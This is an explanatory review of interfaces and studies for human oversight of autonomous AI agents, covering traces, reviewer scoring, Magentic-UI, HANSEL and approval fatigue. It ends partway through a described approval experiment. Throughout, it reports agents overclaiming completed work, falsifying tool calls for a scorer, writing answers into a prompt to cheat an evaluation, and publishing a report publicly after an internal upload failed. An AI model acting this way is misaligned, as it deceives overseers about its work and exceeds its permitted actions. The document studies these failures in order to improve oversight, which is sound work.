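# Interpretability interfaces for human oversight of autonomous agents

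## What is an oversight interface, and what can it show?

An oversight interface is the display and controls a person uses to follow, check and steer an AI agent. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The person supervising it, called the operator, can approve its actions, correct it or stop it. An oversight interface may be as simple as a terminal window and a final message, or it may include a timeline of steps and a view of every changed file.

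Operators depend on this display because they seldom watch the work directly. An agent may read dozens of files and run a long series of commands while its operator does something else, but the operator is still responsible for the result. Most of the recent evidence on how well people oversee agents concerns coding agents, because software developers adopted agents early and their tools keep detailed records.

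### One run, from instruction to result

*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its coding agent Claude Code, includes a small example. The operator types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model, Claude, asks to run the project's tests, and three fail. It asks to read auth.ts and its tests. Then it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a message reporting that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass. The message contains no further request, so the run ends. A run is one execution of a task by an agent, from instruction to result. Many papers call it a trajectory.

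A language model such as Claude only produces text, so it relies on the software around it, which developers call the harness, to run the tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

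The harness also writes the log, the full record of a run. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the operator's own machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. To compare logs from different coding agents, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, convert each one into a sequence of triples,

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)],

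where t is the thought the model wrote, a the action it took and r the result that came back. In the example above, a₁ is the command that runs the tests and r₁ is the three failures. Some logs hold much more. The research tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) also records the complete text that the model received before each call, so that a researcher can look up what the agent had in front of it and need not guess from what it produced.

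Few operators read all this. The interface shows them the trace, which is a selection of steps, reasons, summaries and screenshots. Some material is lost along the way. Claude Code, for example, can delegate part of a job to subagents, which work separately and return only a summary. When a conversation grows longer than the model can take in, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that early instructions may get lost in this summary. An operator could then see an instruction in the log and wrongly assume that the agent is still working under it.

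### Three kinds of information, with different authors

An interface can show what the agent did, what it writes about its work and its reasons, and what somebody has measured inside the model. How each of these can be false depends largely on who produced it.

Tool calls, their results, file changes and screenshots are records of action. The model writes the request, but the harness records the result, so these records are usually the best evidence an operator has. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that coding agents may modify their own tests. In the example, the three tests would also have passed if Claude had removed their checks and left the bug in place, but the record of file changes shows that Claude edited auth.ts and left the test file unchanged.

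Most misleading records of an agent's actions are genuine but describe something other than what they are taken to show. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it referred to the previous version of the software, and the new one had not started. Forgery is rarer but worse, and a log is good evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which agents that expected a scorer to inspect their records falsified some of the tool calls.

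The agent's own account includes its progress notes, its final report and its reasoning text, which is what a model writes for itself before it acts or answers. On commercial systems, the model usually did not write the reasoning text that the operator sees. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* explains that the visible text is a summary by a different model, that no setting returns the original, and that on recent models even the summary is off until a programmer turns it on. OpenAI does not return the raw text through its programming interface either, and the sample log entries in Bolin's article pair a short summary with an encrypted block. Even the original text may not show what drove the agent's action.

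Final reports are easier to test, because anyone with the log can check the report against it. Yang and colleagues did this for 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review folders of files, then used the tool calls to see which files the agents had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that it was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues made these tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so Yang and colleagues' figure is the better guide to everyday work.

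Measurements from inside the model come from a tool that a researcher built, typically a small program trained to recognize some property, such as uncertainty, in the numbers the model computes as it works. The measurements go wrong when the tool has learned to respond to something that happened to accompany that property in its training examples.

### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. All but one used agents for work several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, though on separate teams. The researchers identified four forms of oversight, and they acknowledge that their questions about the periods before, during and after a run helped shape the list.

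The first form of control is the one operators set in advance. One developer kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of standing instructions for the agent and considered it the project's most important asset. Others kept the default settings. Interfaces support this form of control with permission modes. In Claude Code's manual mode, the operator gets an approval prompt to allow or refuse each file edit and shell command before the agent carries it out. In another mode, a classifier screens most actions and blocks the risky ones without an approval prompt.

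In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan and divide the job into pieces small enough to test separately. Several developers put effort into this stage so they would have less to fix later, and one would write the few crucial lines of code himself when the agent repeatedly misunderstood what he wanted. They found it hard to know how much to spell out. One habitually told the agent to use Python in projects where any colleague would have assumed it.

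The developers rarely monitored agents live. Most never set out to read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and they noticed trouble through crude signs, such as a run that went on too long. Intervening during a run didn't work well either. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the instruction and start over. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers rarely monitored agents because the tasks were small. On production software, they mostly delegated jobs that took an agent a minute or less, so it was sensible to wait for the result. Of the study's findings, the lack of live monitoring will generalize least well to agents that run for hours.

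The developers talked more about review afterwards than about any of the other three forms. They went through the changed files, ran tests and sometimes had a second model judge the work. One developer approved every line of code that was to join a larger system, and another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewers complained that they had only a superficial understanding of code they had not written, and that they had to start the review again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else while fixing the fault.

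Under this load they took shortcuts. The most tempting is to treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct, and one developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. Yang and colleagues collected cases where tests missed errors. In one, 225 tests passed and the agent reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository and the requested delivery had not happened. In another, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test against a stand-in for the real program, then hung as soon as the user tried it. Errors like these are silent defects, which no failed test or warning reveals.

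Some developers judged the work by the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. Yet one of them had found that an agent may make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently. Many relied on a quick look at the output and the agent's summary of its changes, though such summaries often don't match the log. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was reassured when they agreed, but agreement is reassuring only if the agents don't share the same mistakes. Over-trust means accepting an agent's work more readily than its reliability warrants.

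Dhanorkar and colleagues do not regard these shortcuts as laziness, and the amount of code to review supports their view. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000, which is more than anyone reads closely. Some shortcuts must let through fewer faults than others, but we cannot tell which from interviews, because neither the interviewers nor the participants know how many faults there were to find.

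### How to score a reviewer

Researchers test an oversight interface by giving reviewers a set of runs when they already know which runs are faulty and what the faults are. The most important measures are the hit rate (H), which is the share of faulty runs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate (FA), which is the share of sound runs that the reviewer rejects. They also record how long the review took and how confident the reviewer was.

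Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and 50 of them are faulty. One reviewer checks every run, catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. A second reviewer approves every run without reading it.

| | Checks every run | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs caught (of 50) | 30 | 0 |
| Sound runs rejected (of 950) | 95 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 885 (88.5%) | 950 (95%) |
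| Faulty runs among those accepted | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

The second reviewer is more accurate despite doing nothing. Accuracy alone is misleading here because sound runs are so common that the careful reviewer's 95 needless rejections outweigh the 30 real catches, and because it counts both errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, checking is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a needless rejection (95 divided by 30). Accuracy also depends on the mix of runs. If half of them were faulty, the careful reviewer would be right 75% of the time and the second reviewer 50%.

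Counting only the catches would be no better. Without some limit or cost on false alarms, rejecting everything would detect every error, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) observes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones, and scores the two abilities together with formulas from signal detection theory:

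d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA) and c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)].

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a reviewer tells faulty work from sound work, and is zero for someone who rejects both at the same rate. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to reject anything. The careful reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.51, and so leans moderately toward accepting work.

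An overseer can have a high d′ and still misjudge most runs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.12, well above the careful reviewer's. Across the 1,000 runs, however, an overseer with these rates would reject 551 sound ones and judge only about 45% of all runs correctly. The study also records whether an overseer that rejects faulty work names the actual fault, since one that rejects work readily will reject some faulty work by luck.

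Review time can differ between systems with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Reviewers' confidence also matters, because a reviewer who has missed a fault but feels unsure may look again or ask a colleague, while one who feels certain will not.

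## How should a finished run be displayed so that a reviewer finds the errors?

A person reviewing a finished run has to work out what the agent did and then decide whether the result is right. In the user studies of 2025 and 2026, better displays helped reviewers work out more quickly what the agent did, but were much less help in judging the result.

Reading the agent's closing message is the quickest way to review a run, but the message leaves out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared closing reports with logs across 5,851 real coding sessions. A report mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report and asked to list the kinds of action the agent had taken recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Summaries should omit some detail, but the greater problem for reviewers is that reports covered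 no less of the work in sessions that later needed a human correction. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a report's coverage that something went wrong, and needs a view of the run itself.

### Two older principles

Military researchers worked on such views before language-model agents existed. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes the Situation-awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness means understanding what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The model sorts the information an operator needs into three matching levels. Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its goal, plan and progress. Level 2 is why the agent is doing it, including its constraints. Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen and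 how uncertain that is. In a phone's navigation app, the route belongs to level 1, the accident that caused a detour to level 2, and the arrival time, with its margin of error, to level 3.

Experiments gave the model partial support. In one series, participants planned the defense of a military base with an agent that recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup. In three of every eight trials, information the agent lacked made B the better plan, so participants had to recognize when to overrule it. Participants performed better when the display included the agent's reasons. Adding its projections increased their trust in the agent but didn't improve their performance further. In a second experiment, participants did better when the display also showed what the agent was uncertain about and why.

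A different series of studies used a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad. Participants had better situation awareness when they saw the robot's projections, but the gain disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. Cha and colleagues note that uncertainty may be less useful under severe time pressure. The reviewer of a finished run usually has minutes to spare, so their situation is closer to the planner's than to the soldier's. After a run, the agent has nothing left to predict, so Level 3 instead covers how well founded the result is and what the agent assumed.

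The second principle is to give an overview first and details on demand. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) show why a reviewer needs an overview. They went through 96 runs of web-browsing agents by hand and marked the steps a person would need to check the answer. Runs averaged 12.26 steps, of which only 3.09 were needed. The others were page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

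An overview may divide a run into the steps of a plan, the sources behind an answer or the conditions that the answer must meet. An error that falls outside the chosen units will be hard to see.

### The Magentic-UI trace

Magentic-UI is an open-source research interface from Microsoft for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. At the start of a run, the model drafts a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, and the operator can edit the list before accepting it (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

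The screen then splits in two. The left half shows the text, with the task at the top and each plan step below it as a banner containing the individual actions and the agent's explanations of them. When the agent completes a step, the banner collapses into a summary of its actions. The final answer comes at the end, with any files the agent produced. The right half shows the agent's browser, live during the run and as a series of screenshots afterwards. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

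Around the trace, a side panel lists the operator's other runs and marks those that need attention, and a chat box accepts follow-up questions. During the run, the interface also shows approval prompts before risky actions.

By the transparency model, this trace has plenty of level 1 and level 2 information but little at level 3. It has no place for what the agent assumed or failed to find. The overview is also almost entirely text that the model wrote (the plan, the summaries and the final answer), while the screenshots, which are better evidence, are one layer below the overview. The overview can also contain very little detail, since the median plan had two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used.

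Organizing a review around the agent's plan is risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further a coding agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than the actual work. If the same holds for step summaries, an overview organized by plan will be least accurate for the runs that strayed furthest from it.

### Small errors inside sensible steps

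*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this trace and possible replacements for it. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once. They could edit plans, take over the browser and try again, so the results measure the person and the agent together. The first task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and one of nine completed attempts had the wrong result. The second was to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and five of ten were wrong. The third was to calculate how much a family would save over four visits in a year by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and ten of twelve attempts were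 wrong.

The pizza error was a mismatch between the log and the cart. A participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

The aquarium errors were harder to spot. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI happened to prompt them about it and the other because they were watching at the right moment.

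Many participants looked at the final result first and opened the trace only if something seemed off. This habit catches absurd answers but can miss a wrong dollar figure for savings, which looks much like a correct one. Some participants had doubts but didn't pursue them. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that the agent had returned only five of six recipes and considered that "probably good enough", which is reasonable when little depends on the result.

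Participants found the trace pleasant to use. In what appear to be the same sessions, Mozannar and colleagues recorded a score of 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and 11 of the 12 participants did not find the system unnecessarily complex. Satisfaction scores like these are almost no help in judging whether reviewers catch errors.

### Flowchart, citations or requirements

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues drew three shorter displays of finished runs by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that each opened a supporting screenshot when clicked. The specification display listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one the agent had fulfilled. Below these it listed the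 assumptions the agent had made, and it did not show the order of events. For museum passes, a requirement might be that the price covers all four family members, and an assumption might be that they bring no guests.

Eight of the 12 participants had been in the first study. Each participant reviewed three finished runs per display, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, and could always open the original Magentic-UI trace. They judged whether each result was correct or answered that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as right for some tasks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

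| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Mean time per review | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Participants judged both correct and incorrect answers most accurately with the requirements display, so its higher catch rate did not come from a general tendency to reject answers. It was also the slowest display to use, and participants opened the full trace eight times with it, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some found it confusing to see conditions separated from the sequence of events. The extra time may explain part of the advantage, since people who look longer and open the trace more often will find more errors.

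The ranking is suggestive at best, because each display was tested on different tasks. The flowchart's wrong answers were about hikes in Yellowstone and a link to dog genome files, while the requirements display had two questions about gyms. If the gym errors were easier to see, that could explain the whole gap. Two wrong answers per display are too few to tell whether the gap came from the displays or the tasks.

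Participants' written explanations are better evidence of the flowchart's weakness. Six of the 12 said at some point that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the overall process was sensible and that they might have followed a similar one. Most failed runs do follow a sensible process. For example, an agent may visit the right site and open the right page, then misread a price. A flowchart shows the correct steps but not the misreading.

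Others were reassured to see that every criterion had a screenshot and didn't examine them all. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, while sources could help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Reviewers have to read the sources to get that benefit.

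### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

In the third study, which was a fairer test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 12 new participants and combined the best parts of the three designs in one interface. It showed the full trace with the list of requirements and assumptions below it. A green tick marked a completed requirement, a yellow question mark an unknown one, and a red cross a contradicted one. Each entry linked to highlighted passages in the text and the screenshots, and the screenshots linked to the websites themselves.

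Every participant reviewed four runs with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tasks with interfaces, so this time neither display could benefit from being paired with easier tasks. Participants had about five minutes per run and could search the web freely.

Participants were correct in 35 of 48 judgments (73%) with the old trace and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old trace and none with the new interface. The hit rate therefore stayed at 54%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 8% to zero.

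The larger changes were in time and confidence, and the researchers report them as Hedges' g. This statistic expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread among individual scores, so that seconds and confidence ratings can stand on one scale:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s, with J ≈ 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9).

When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old trace, so they found errors about 15% faster. The effect size g is the difference between the averages (−41.2 seconds) divided by the pooled standard deviation (61.7 seconds) and multiplied by J, which corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. J is 0.97 for two groups of 13, which gives g = −0.65. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, regardless of sign.

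Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface (4.82 out of 7) than with the old trace (3.64; g = 0.85). With the old trace, participants were also much more confident when they rightly accepted an answer (5.05) than when they wrongly accepted one (3.64). A team could have used that difference, for example by taking a second look at every hesitant approval. With the new interface, confidence was about the same for right (4.71) and wrong (4.82) acceptances, so hesitation no longer helped identify the mistakes.

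With only 12 participants, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero. Both calculations treat the judgments as independent, although the same person made several of them, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

The unchanged catch rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 24 wrong answers per interface and a catch rate of 54%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.54 × 0.46 / 24), or about 14 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either an improvement or a decline of 25 points. To detect a rise from 54% to 64% in four studies out of five, researchers would need roughly 375 judgments of wrong answers per interface. The study does more or less rule out that the new interface cut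 the share of errors reviewers miss from nearly half to almost none.

### The same pattern with live web pages

Zhang and colleagues got similar results with a quite different display. Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the web pages that an agent's answer is based on. It then opens those pages inside the interface with the agent's search terms and filters restored and the relevant passages highlighted in red.

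An ordinary source link loses the state of the page the agent used. In one HANSEL example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent applies the right filters but searches in Highland Park, a different city. A user who follows an ordinary link may land on the site's default page and have to rebuild the search to see the mistake. HANSEL highlights the wrong location on the page, where the user can correct it and find the right answer.

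Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong, and had to submit the correct answer themselves. Both groups had the step-by-step record, along with either HANSEL or source links. Those who succeeded took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with source links. Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. Some participants accepted an answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected actions, without asking whether those actions were right.

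When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Adding the third Grunde-McLaughlin study brings the totals to 32 of 52 with the new displays and 30 of 52 with the old ones. This pooling is crude because the tasks differed. Still, two independent teams found that reviewers using the new displays were faster and more confident but caught few, if any, more errors.

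One reason may be that both experiments let people redo the task. With source links, Zhang and colleagues' participants often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, some before looking at anything else. This takes longer but catches errors well, so people could still check the agent's work effectively with the old displays. At work, few people would redo a task they had delegated to avoid doing it. A better display might therefore improve accuracy more than these studies suggest. It might also do more harm, because a confident reviewer has even less reason to check elsewhere.

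### Finding facts in a run

Displays have a clearer advantage when the reviewer knows what to look for. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits a run into several views: a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls, a chart of how long each activity took, a list of files and a terminal. Eight participants answered questions about runs of 19 to 40 minutes in which an agent trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical questions. Each participant read one run in AgentGUI and another in the Hermes Dashboard, an existing viewer that showed the same categories of information.

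Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.023 for time and p = 0.031 for accuracy), though a single score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap.

Eight people can support a conclusion like this because each used both interfaces. The researchers calculated the difference between the interfaces for each participant, then tested how often randomly swapping the labels "AgentGUI" and "dashboard" would produce an average difference at least as large. With eight participants, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of swaps, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. The result for questions about how the agent spent its time reached that minimum, which means that all eight participants were faster with AgentGUI. A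 small sample can show that an effect this consistent exists, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. Zhao and colleagues also told participants where to look in each interface, which removed much of the searching that a real reviewer has to do.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a structure of connected steps. Participants understood runs and diagnosed errors better with it than with conventional logs.

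Answering questions about a run is still much easier than judging it. In one of the runs that Zhao and colleagues used, the agent was supposed to improve a prompt but, against its instructions, wrote the answers to its practice questions into it. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the test. A reviewer could correctly report the duration of every step and the name of every output file and still approve that run. The reviewer has to think to ask whether the agent cheated, and a display organized around time and files gives them no particular reason to do so.

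### What to put on the display

The aquarium task shows what is missing from a tidy account of a process. Let a be the daily price for an adult, c₅ and c₂ the prices for the children aged five and two, and M the cost of the annual passes. The saving over four visits is

S = 4(2a + c₅ + c₂) − M.

A sensible agent looks up the daily prices and the passes, then multiplies and subtracts. Each of these steps belongs in a flowchart, and a reviewer who checks the multiplication will find it correct. Participants in the third study often checked the arithmetic, because they could be sure of it, and then missed an error elsewhere. If the agent's guess at c₅ is $5 too low, the answer is off by $20. If residents pay $5 less per adult and the family lives in Seattle, it is off by another $40. Both errors occur within a step called something like "find ticket prices", which the agent did carry out.

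A green tick beside "ticket prices found" would make matters worse if the agent had not found the prices. In the third study, the researchers placed ticks by hand and deliberately matched them to the trace, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent's text incorrectly said it had been met. The ticks looked like the results of an inspection, but they only repeated the agent's claims in a more persuasive form. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence.

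The table below combines problems from several participants' aquarium runs and supposes that the agent's arithmetic was right.

| Part of the answer | What the agent did | What the display should show |
|---|---|---|
| Price for the five-year-old | Found no price and estimated one | Unknown, with the estimate marked as a guess |
| Washington residency | Left the residents' box unticked | Assumption: the family lives elsewhere |
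| Dates of the four visits | Used one price although prices change daily | Assumption: every visit costs the same |
| Official prices | Took prices from another website | Contradicted, with a link to the page it used |
| Multiplication and subtraction | Calculated correctly from these inputs | Supported, with the calculation |

The first principle is to state the agent's assumptions. An agent makes many small choices that nobody could have listed in advance, and these may depend only on the layout of a page. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington for the task about the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, but outside Washington for the task about the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. Half the participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. The list also helps when a question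 has no single right answer. In the first study, three participants each wanted to handle the aquarium's changing prices differently, using the average, the maximum or only the weekend price.

The display should also link each claim to its evidence as the agent saw it. The 12 experienced users whom Yan and colleagues interviewed distrusted agents' summaries because existing traces often describe actions without proof that they happened. In the pizza task, a link from "three items in the cart" to a picture of the cart would have shown the participant the contradiction. Details on a live page, such as a price, may have changed since the agent read it, so a careful design keeps both a link to the page and a screenshot. Automatic selection of evidence can also miss pages. HANSEL found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, and a reviewer who sees only its selection has no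 sign that a page is missing.

The display needs a separate, visible place for missing information. One participant in the second study preferred the requirements display because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the flowchart and the citations conveyed more confidence than the run justified. In an extreme case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia answered from general knowledge without consulting a page. The answer might be right, but an empty evidence panel shows the reviewer that nothing in the run supports it. The harness can often supply this information more reliably than the model. Smyth and colleagues, for example, needed only the record of tool calls to compare opened and unopened files.

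A display should mark "unknown" and "contradicted" differently because they need different responses. If a price is unknown, somebody should look it up, but if it contradicts the official site, the answer is wrong as it stands. A display with only ticks and blanks shows both as blanks, which a reviewer in a hurry may read as minor omissions.

The evidence for these four principles comes mainly from the second study and participants' comments. The interface in the third study followed all four to some extent, and it saved time but did not raise the catch rate. One plausible explanation is that its marks depended on the agent's account, so a false claim went uncorrected in every layer of the display. The obvious remedy is to base the marks on an independent check of the log.

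Checking an agent's claims against its log is difficult to automate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model decide whether the log supported claims in agents' reports, and a human coder then checked 99 of its verdicts. The coder found 63 of the claims unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those, so an interface that relied on it would have put a green tick beside more than half of the unsupported claims. The sample was not random, so the rate will differ in practice, but the researchers considered the verdicts too unreliable to draw any conclusion from. Until checkers improve, a label such as "the agent reports this", with a link to the relevant page, is safer than a tick.

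## When should a person step in while the agent is running?

Reviewing a finished run comes too late for some mistakes. If an agent has emailed a confidential file or deleted a colleague's work, even a perfect display can only show the operator what happened. Operators can step in earlier, at several points that call for different judgments.

| Point of intervention | What the operator decides | Main difficulty |
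|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Whether the agent is about to do the right job | The plan leaves out choices that come up later |
| Approving each action | Whether one command or edit may go ahead | Nearly every request is harmless, so attention fades |
| Checking at intervals | Whether the work so far is right | Checks take time, and some errors can't be undone |
| Taking over | When to stop the agent and do a step by hand | The operator has to be watching |
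| Editing an earlier step and rerunning | What the agent should have done differently | The operator has to find the right step first |

Magentic-UI supports plans, action approvals and takeovers in one interface. Most commercial tools ask for approval one command at a time and usually show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

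### Plans and direction

More developers step in to correct an agent's direction than to stop something dangerous. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents why they intervene. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%). Others were a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), changes beyond the request (51%) and a risky or destructive command (34%). Misunderstandings presumably also happen more often than destructive commands, so the survey does not show that developers care less about danger.

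A plan is a good place to catch a misunderstanding because it is short, uses ordinary language and comes before any work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of approval prompts for single actions. A user may reject a decent plan because reading it reminded them of a requirement they forgot to mention, but with a rejection rate this high, users are evidently reading the plans.

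Many dangerous choices arise from obstacles that no plan anticipates. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Someone who had approved the plan "upload the report" would have had no chance to object.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Approval prompts cover these unplanned actions, but a developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. This can lead to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either bypassed permissions or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

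*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt had shown a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it allows any code in the script to run. We can't estimate how often automatic approval goes wrong from reports of mishaps, since nobody reports the sessions that went well.

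Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful about its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, which is not a significant difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve.

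A similar drift appears when people review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they wrote 22% fewer comments. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell. Some reviewers may have learned which of an agent's changes were safe, so the trend alone doesn't prove that they became careless.

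For the same reason, software should not infer a stable preference from repeated approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that such approvals may reflect fatigue instead. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If the operator in the upload incident had refused only that one website, the agent could have tried another.

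### The Claude Code experiment

Claude Code's users approve 97% of action prompts. This doesn't show that they are inattentive, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless. To test users' attention fairly, researchers need to include a request they know is dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it never ran anything harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

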